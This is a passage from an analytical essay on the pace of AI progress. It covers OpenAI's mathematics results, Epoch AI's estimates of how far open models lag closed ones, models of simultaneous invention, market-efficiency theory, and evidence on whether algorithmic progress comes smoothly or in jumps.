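The August results were solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten mathematical problems. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that each result had cost less than $2,000 in computing at the prices of an existing model. He pointed out that OpenAI had not revealed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. A rival needs that number to judge whether the approach is worth copying, because if only one attempt in ten succeeded, each solution would cost ten times as much.

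OpenAI disclosed more on October 6, when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and most results came from one fixed procedure that used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI did not publish the prompts or the model's name. Rivals learned a good deal about what such a model could do and how much computing it used, but little that would help them train one.

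What outsiders learned was also provisional. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. On October 26 it announced three more results. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, it released the model's work on two of them but withheld the third, a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory (part of the mathematics behind particle physics), while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Outsiders therefore couldn't check even that result.

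### How quickly rivals catch up

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the open model with the highest score so far on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and found the most recent date on which the overall leader was not clearly better than that model. The lag for each day was the time since that date.

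For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on April 20, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first model to pass that score, on November 18, 2025, so by those scores Kimi K2.6 was five months behind when it was released. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates the index many times from random samples of the test results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats an earlier leader in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch required a higher score outright, the average lag would rise from four months to six.

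The true gap is probably larger than four months. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although poor service from companies that host open models may exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of test. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6–7 months in October 2026.

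Unreleased models are a further problem, since Epoch can compare only models that outsiders have tested. If a leading developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a matching open model comes out four months after that release, the open developer is seven months behind. If the open developer also tested its model for a month before release, the gap is six months.

Leads at the top are short too. In 2026 Epoch AI measured how long each model had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from its release until the release of a model that beat it. GPT-4, released in March 2023, led for 352 days. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch counted any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, however small, so some of the changes may not reflect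 a real difference.

Many of the new leaders replaced a model from the same company, so seven weeks is also not how long it takes one company to catch another. By the scores and dates in a later version of Epoch's data, only nine of the 17 changes moved the lead to a different company, and only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google held it. Between those nine changes, a company kept the lead for a median of about 11 weeks. OpenAI's longest run after GPT-4 lasted seven months, from April to November 2025. The last of the nine changes came in June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead by less than one point, though the earlier version of the data put it slightly behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro.

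These figures lend some support to the analogy. When a company gains an advantage, others usually match its results within months, so either its methods spread or other developers find equally good ones. More computing power can't easily explain why open models catch up. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a tenth of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-5, yet Kimi K2.5 scored 148 less than six months after GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and distillation or special preparation for the tests may account for some of Moonshot's success. Still, better methods could account for much of the tenfold difference in computing.

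### Spreading information and creating it

Market efficiency describes how quickly prices reflect information that already exists. A gain in AI capability may need information that doesn't exist yet, such as the result of an experiment no one has run. Even in Grossman and Stiglitz's model, where information is costly, it already exists and any trader can buy it.

Suppose a training method became possible in January 2020. A developer discovered it in January 2023, used it secretly for six months and then released a model based on it, which a rival matched four months later. Two companies were then using the method, three years and ten months after it became possible. Epoch's measure would record only the last four months. The six months of secrecy resemble the inside information in Fama's strong form of market efficiency, but a measure of how fast news spreads would miss the first three years,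 because no one had discovered the method yet.

AI developers can keep up with one another perfectly and still all make the same mistake. They did this when they followed OpenAI's 2020 advice and trained their models on too little text. The advice had spread so efficiently that a comparison between companies would have shown hardly any lag.

Short lags are therefore good evidence that when one developer publicly uses a valuable method, others don't neglect it for years. They are weak evidence about methods a developer is holding back, and no evidence about methods nobody has found. Christiano's argument needs the stronger claim that somebody will find a valuable method soon after it becomes possible.

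### When rivals have the same idea

Evidence about simultaneous invention bears more directly on that stronger claim. If several people usually reach the same idea independently, an idea that one of them misses or keeps secret probably won't stay hidden for long.

In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the telephone. The sociologist Robert Merton later studied 264 cases with Elinor Barber and argued that multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science. Such lists show that multiple discovery happens often, but not how often, as a share of all ideas, because they leave out the ideas that only one person had.

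A simple model can fill in the missing part. Suppose that every idea is equally easy to find, that people search independently, and that an average of m people find each idea. The number of finders then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent chance events:

P(k) = e^(−m) m^k / k!

Here P(k) is the share of ideas with exactly k finders. The ratio of ideas with three finders to ideas with two is m/3. Merton counted 51 ideas with three finders and 179 with two, so m is about 0.85.

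| Separate finders | Merton's cases | Number in the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unknown | 490 |
| One | Not counted | 419 |
| Two | 179 | 179 |
| Three | 51 | 51 |
| Four | 17 | 11 |
| Five or more | 17 | 2 |

In this model, 43% of the available ideas can go unfound even when many others are discovered independently by more than one person. (The historian Derek de Solla Price suggested a similar model in 1963.) Doubling the number of independent searchers would reduce the unfound share to 18%, which is a simple version of Christiano's point about crowding. But AI researchers read the same papers, so they may look in the same places, and extra searchers would then help less.

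The model also predicts too few cases in which many people found the same idea. Merton found 17 cases with five or more finders, and the model predicts only two. Some ideas were evidently much easier to find than others, so the hard ones are more likely to go unfound than the average suggests. The counts are also uncertain. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected that such lists often treat different inventions as the same because they share a general name. The lists may also miss people who abandoned their work after learning that somebody had beaten them.

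Discoveries described as simultaneous are often made years apart. In Merton's data, only about a fifth of the cases happened within a year, while about a third were ten years or more apart. In that third, someone had already shown the idea to be possible, yet it took at least another decade for someone else to find it independently.

Patent lawsuits offer some evidence of how often competing companies copy one another. Christopher Cotropia and Mark Lemley reported in 2009 that American patent owners alleged copying in only about 11% of the complaints they studied, and that courts found it in fewer than 2% of cases. Most of the companies accused of infringement may therefore have developed the invention on their own. However, a patent owner can usually win without proving copying, and so has little reason to allege it. Many patents also have such vague boundaries that two companies can infringe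 the same one with quite different products.

In AI it is especially hard to know whether two discoveries are independent. Moonshot published a method for training reasoning models at almost the same time as DeepSeek published R1. Neither seems to have copied the other, but both had seen OpenAI's o1 and knew it had been trained with reinforcement learning. They may have taken the general approach from o1 and worked out the details separately.

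The Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the smooth flow of a fluid can break down mathematically, is a recent example of how little a rival needs to know. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had a breakthrough on August 15, 2026, after almost a year of work on related questions with help from Anthropic's and OpenAI's AI systems. On September 8, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof from an unreleased model. OpenAI says it started work after hearing rumours on September 1 that somebody had solved two famous problems, and that its AI agents reached a solution in about 88 hours (quoted in Willison's 2026 post with the same title as the paper).

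Buckmaster says OpenAI sent its first prompt after information about his work had reached the company. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that he and Alpöge accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denies. Even if OpenAI's account is complete, the two discoveries were not fully independent, because OpenAI had already heard a rumour suggesting that such a problem might be solvable.

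A rumour like this can change whether a search is worth doing. In the earlier calculation of search costs, if news of a rival's success raises the chance of success from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2, the smallest gain worth pursuing falls to a tenth of what it was. A developer can then start work on something it would have ignored the week before, even though it has learned nothing about how to do it. This may explain some of the rapid catching up among AI developers. If so, they would be much faster at finding what somebody has already found than at finding it first.

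## Whether efficiency would make progress smooth

Progress could still come in jumps even if AI developers had none of the problems described so far. They could afford every test worth running, know one another's methods, and take every gain worth more than the cost of finding it. Efficiency limits the profit people can expect, not the size of a change.

### Why efficient prices jump

In finance this is a theorem. Paul Samuelson (1965, reprinted 2015), in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*, showed that if a price already includes everything traders expect, they can't predict its next change. Let V be what a contract will eventually pay and Φₜ the information available on day t. The price is the best forecast of V:

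Pₜ = E[V | Φₜ].

Tomorrow's price will be tomorrow's forecast. But anyone who expects to raise a forecast tomorrow should raise it today, so on average the price does not change:

E[Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ | Φₜ] = 0.

Mathematicians call such a series a martingale. Samuelson extended the result to prices that rise by a constant average percentage, which suits shares better because their owners want a normal return. (The rule is not exact. Sims (1980), in *Martingale-Like Behavior of Prices*, warned that competitive prices need not be martingales. The normal return may itself change predictably, for example if investors become more cautious in a recession.)

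Suppose a bushel of wheat will sell for $8 in September if there is a drought and $5 if there isn't, and traders put the chance of a drought at one in three. A contract for September wheat then costs $6. When a reliable forecast in July shows whether there will be a drought, the price goes straight to $8 or $5. The expected change is zero, because a one-in-three chance of gaining $2 balances a two-in-three chance of losing $1. If the price instead rose gradually from $6 to $8 over the two weeks after a drought forecast, that would be evidence against efficiency, because anyone who had read the forecast could buy on the first day and expect a profit.

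An efficient price can also move smoothly if the news arrives in small pieces. The total movement in the wheat price has a standard deviation of about $1.41 whether traders learn everything at once or bit by bit. If a hundred daily weather reports each resolve an equal share of the uncertainty, a typical daily change is only about 14 cents. The market is equally efficient in both cases, and the size of each price change depends on how much the weather report reveals.

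Samuelson's theorem is also about prices, which can be unpredictable even when the events behind them are predictable. A commenter under Yudkowsky's *Markets are Anti-Inductive* (2009) explained this with a biased coin that has come up heads nine times in a row. By a standard rule, the chance of another head is 10/11. Heads is a good prediction, but a contract that pays $1 for heads should already cost about 91 cents, so its buyer can't expect a profit.

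AI capability corresponds to the coin, and shares in AI companies correspond to the contract. Capability could rise for years exactly as expected without giving investors an excess return, because share prices would already include the growth. It could also jump unexpectedly, and share prices would jump with it. Neither pattern would show that the market was inefficient.

### Two worlds with the same expected growth

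Imagine that in world A, AI capability rises by 5% every month. In world B most months bring no progress at all, but each month has a 1-in-20 chance of doubling capability. Expected monthly growth is the same in both worlds, because in world B the average month multiplies capability by

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.05.

Over five years, capability in world A rises smoothly, by about 19-fold. Capability in world B also rises 19-fold on average, but a few very lucky outcomes pull that average up. It typically doubles three times, at unpredictable moments, and ends at eight times its original level.

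| Doublings in five years | Chance in world B | Final capability |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | 19% | 1 or 2 times the original |
| Two | 23% | 4 times |
| Three | 23% | 8 times |
| Four | 17% | 16 times |
| Five | 10% | 32 times |
| Six or more | 8% | At least 64 times |

Developers in world B may be perfectly efficient. Suppose a month of searching costs $5 million and a doubling is worth $100 million to the developer who finds it. On average, the search breaks even. Nobody can do better by waiting for a promising month, because all months look equally promising beforehand.

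A doubling equals only about 14 months of progress in world A, so it may not count as a jump, but rarer and larger gains can produce the same expected growth. If each month has a 1-in-200 chance of multiplying capability by 11, expected growth is still 5% a month. In about three cases out of four, five years pass with no gain, and each gain equals about four years of progress in world A.

Competition may still affect when an invention arrives. In Barzel's model, it leads firms to launch an invention earlier than would be best for society, but the invention still arrives all at once.

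### Christiano's reply

In the 2021 debate, a commenter argued against Christiano that actual AI progress won't necessarily be smooth even if its expected value follows a smooth curve. In the commenter's example, two worlds have the same expected curve, but people in one of them would see no progress most of the time and then see capability double.

Christiano replied that he already gave a fast takeoff substantial probability, and asked how confident the commenter thought he was. He put similar odds on other strange futures, such as an economy that grows very quickly even though AI has automated only a moderate share of mental work. He doubted that he could spread his probabilities much more widely.

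This reply is a concession that smoothness is a matter of probability. Elsewhere in his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano divided his view into two claims: valuable areas usually attract many people, and giant jumps are rare in areas where many people are making steady progress. Only the first claim is about efficiency, and someone could fully accept it while rejecting the second.

The commenter and Christiano came closer to agreeing about new ideas. The commenter suggested that putting a new idea into practice usually takes so much detailed work that the first version is only slightly better than what people already use. The idea would then change the speed of progress without suddenly raising its level. Christiano said this was broadly compatible with his view, though he expects the first version to be worse than the existing method.

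Suppose the old method scores 100 and improves by 20% a year, while a new one scores 25 and doubles every year. The new method takes the lead in the third year, with 200 against 173. The best available score goes from 100 to 120, 144 and 200, so nobody sees a dramatic leap. But a forecaster who had noticed only the old method would predict a score of about 620 after ten years, while the new one would reach 25,600. Another participant, who also held the continuous view, expected that an outside observer could identify the winning technology at least three years before it transformed the world. That requires the observer to watch the new method while it still performs poorly.

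Another commenter proposed that how smoothly a field progresses depends on how lumpy its available discoveries are and how much effort goes into finding them, so more people would make progress smoother. The first commenter replied that more people would make progress faster, but saw no reason it would be more continuous.

World B shows that both are partly right. With 20 independent teams, each with its own 1-in-20 chance, capability doubles about once a month. That is 12 doublings a year, give or take three or four, so a graph of the whole decade looks steadier. But each step is still a doubling, and people have less time to adjust before the next one.

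### What continuity needs besides efficiency

An argument from efficiency to continuous progress must also assume either that technological gains come from many small, separate improvements or that developers can reach larger improvements through partial versions that are already profitable.

Many small, independent improvements produce smooth progress because good and bad luck average out. Suppose each doubling in world B consisted of 100 separate improvements of about 0.7%. Developers would find about 300 of them in five years, give or take 17, and about two-thirds of the time the total gain would be between sevenfold and ninefold. If developers found whole doublings instead, the equivalent range would be about 2.5-fold to 26-fold. If all 100 small improvements depended on one missing discovery, they might arrive together once somebody made it.

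A large gain can also arrive in smaller steps if partial versions of a technology are profitable, because developers release each version as soon as it makes money. Christiano's argument about a developer with half the money six months earlier relies on this condition, and Yudkowsky's cheetah example describes a case where it fails.

Whether either condition holds depends on the technology. In an early study from 2013, the researcher Katja Grace examined areas of computing including chess, Go and physics simulation. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, reports that she found better methods had contributed about 50–100% as much progress as better hardware. The improvements were mostly incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve over several years. Grace warned that her examples were probably optimistic, since people notice problems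 where progress is fast. Her study also came before AlphaZero broke the old trend in Go.

### Fifty-three technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, provide a larger test. (Farmer is also the co-author of the work with Lo on market efficiency.) They collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly improved, from transistors and solar panels to polystyrene and Japanese beer. If y is the logarithm of a technology's cost, their basic model is

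yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ.

Here μ is the average yearly change and nₜ is a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so a technology that has a bad year doesn't tend to catch up with its old trend line. This is a random walk with drift, the same form as Samuelson's price with a constant average gain.

In the cost records, however, one year of unusually fast decline tends to follow another. Traders would try to profit from such a pattern in a share price until it disappeared, but nobody can trade the cost of polystyrene directly. Some of the pattern may also come from yearly averaging, which can make random changes look related.

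Farmer and Lafond tested the model by pretending to be at various dates in the past. They estimated each trend from the previous five yearly changes, then forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to check. In the simplest version of the model, the average squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, based on m past changes, is proportional to

τ + τ²/m.

The first term comes from accumulated shocks, and the second from errors in estimating the trend. With m = 5, a typical error is about five times as large at ten years as at one year. The actual squared errors were roughly double what this version predicted, but the model fitted them well after Farmer and Lafond allowed for correlation between successive shocks.

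They also found little evidence that extreme shocks were more common than a bell curve implies. This counts against a suggestion in the 2021 debate that a few inventions matter so much that progress remains jumpy even when averaged over many fields. Some trends broke, but the breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

Farmer and Lafond's results support Christiano's idea that forecasters can watch the gap between two methods narrow. The price of solar panels fell by about 10% a year from 1980 to 2013. At that rate, solar should take about 11 years to undercut a competitor that costs a third as much and isn't getting cheaper. Farmer and Lafond's method also estimates the uncertainty in such forecasts, and from 2013 it gave about a 5% chance that solar panels would be no cheaper in 2030.

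Forecasters can also predict costs from how much of a product companies have made, an approach known as Wright's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that these forecasts usually miss in the same direction as forecasts based on time, and by similar amounts. Knowing how much companies produced therefore doesn't remove most of the forecast error.

The most awkward result for AI is that technologies that improved faster also improved less steadily. Farmer and Lafond found that the typical size of a yearly shock was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, both measured in logarithms. If AI methods improved threefold in an average year and followed the same relationship, an ordinary year could bring a gain of anywhere from 1.3-fold to sevenfold. This is a rough extrapolation, because even DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology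 in their data, improved more slowly than that.

The data also can't show how technologies begin. A record of solar panel prices starts after the solar panel was invented, so it leaves out the invention itself. More than half of the 53 technologies were chemicals, which manufacturers could keep selling while making them a little more cheaply each year. These records are therefore evidence that progress is continuous for products that already work, but Yudkowsky is mainly worried about one that doesn't work yet.

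### One invention behind a smooth curve

In AI, researchers can try to separate the contributions of individual ideas. A 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the methods responsible.

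They first took a small modern transformer and removed its improvements one at a time. Most of these had each improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Switching from an LSTM, an older type of network, to a modern transformer with all the improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so their effects partly overlapped.

To explain the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a fairly weak level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, and by extrapolation it was about 77-fold at the computing budgets of 2017.

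| Source of the gain | Estimated gain at 2023 computing budgets |
|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with an early transformer | 352-fold |
| Correcting the balance between model size and training text | 3.7-fold |
| All the other improvements they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress is "more punctuated than smooth exponential trends would suggest." This seems at first to contradict Christiano's rough guess that big jumps account for about 10% of algorithmic progress on the same scale.

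A large invention need not produce a jump in performance on the day it appears. When Yudkowsky mentioned the transformer earlier in his debate with Christiano, Christiano replied that it was hardly visible on a graph of translation quality over time. Yudkowsky answered that an earlier technique for training deeper networks probably hadn't been visible on a graph either, though modern results would have been hard to reach without the ideas that came before them. Gundlach and colleagues' results fit both remarks. The transformer mattered enormously, but much of its advantage came later, as developers trained larger models.

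The computing budgets of notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 each year. If developers discovered nothing new and only trained the same kind of transformer with budgets that grew at that rate, its measured advantage over the LSTM would still rise by about 63% a year, by Gundlach and colleagues' estimates. This would look like steady algorithmic progress to someone who compared each new model with an LSTM, but like no progress to someone who compared it with an ordinary transformer.

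The steadiness comes from the growth of computing budgets. By the same figures, a developer that multiplied its computing power by 100 in one step would make the transformer's advantage about five times larger. Companies instead increased their budgets in stages, and each stage gave them a better product to sell or a stronger case to put to investors. This is the second kind of continuity, in which a large gain arrives gradually because partial versions are profitable. The transformer fit this pattern well because even a small one was better than an LSTM. The Chinchilla experiments' correction to the balance between model size and training text fit it poorly, because the mistake did little harm in small models.

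A figure like 352 makes the estimates look much more certain than they are. Gundlach and colleagues' largest model had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3, so small errors in how the advantage grows become large ones after such a long extrapolation. When they varied the difference in growth rates by 25% either way, the two big changes still accounted for most of the total. They ran no experiments on training data, and 3,360 is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, which leaves room for many small improvements they didn't count.

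A sudden improvement in methods may not cause an equally sudden improvement in AI if methods and computing power depend strongly on each other. Economists often model capability as C = A × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is the computing power used for training, so doubling A always doubles C. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme alternative in which better methods help only as long as there is enough computing power to use them. If automated research suddenly raised A from 20 to 100 while T stayed at 20, capability would barely change until developers acquired more chips. But if developers already had enough chips for T to be 100, the same discovery would make AI five times more capable as soon as they trained a model with it.

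### How fast methods improve

Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress differ widely. Hernandez and Brown found that the computing needed to match a 2012 image-recognition network fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved every eight months, with a plausible range of about five to 14 months. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that the rate had risen to about fourfold a year.

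| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, very small language models | About 1.35-fold |
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition, 2012–2019 | About 1.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, language models on the scale of their time, 2012–2023 | About 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, language models | About 2.8-fold (range 1.8 to 5.3) |
| Amodei, guess in early 2025 | About fourfold |

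Over five years, the lowest rate gives a gain of about 4.5-fold and the highest about 1,000-fold. Part of the difference is real, since the figures cover different tasks, periods and model sizes. But budgets also grew while methods improved, which makes their effects hard to separate. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this might cut Ho and colleagues' total by about a factor of ten.

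None of these yearly rates is evidence that progress was smooth, because fitting a constant rate to ten years of data produces one even if most of the gain came from two inventions. A better test is to look at a particular advance. The most recent large one with an estimate is the change to reasoning models such as o1. In 2025, Ho and Berg estimated that this change was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training computation, though the models also cost much more to run. At 2.8-fold a year, that is more than two years of progress, enough to count as a jump if it had arrived in one step. It seems to have arrived in at least two, because OpenAI's first preview of o1 scored about seven points lower on Epoch's index than the full version released three months later.
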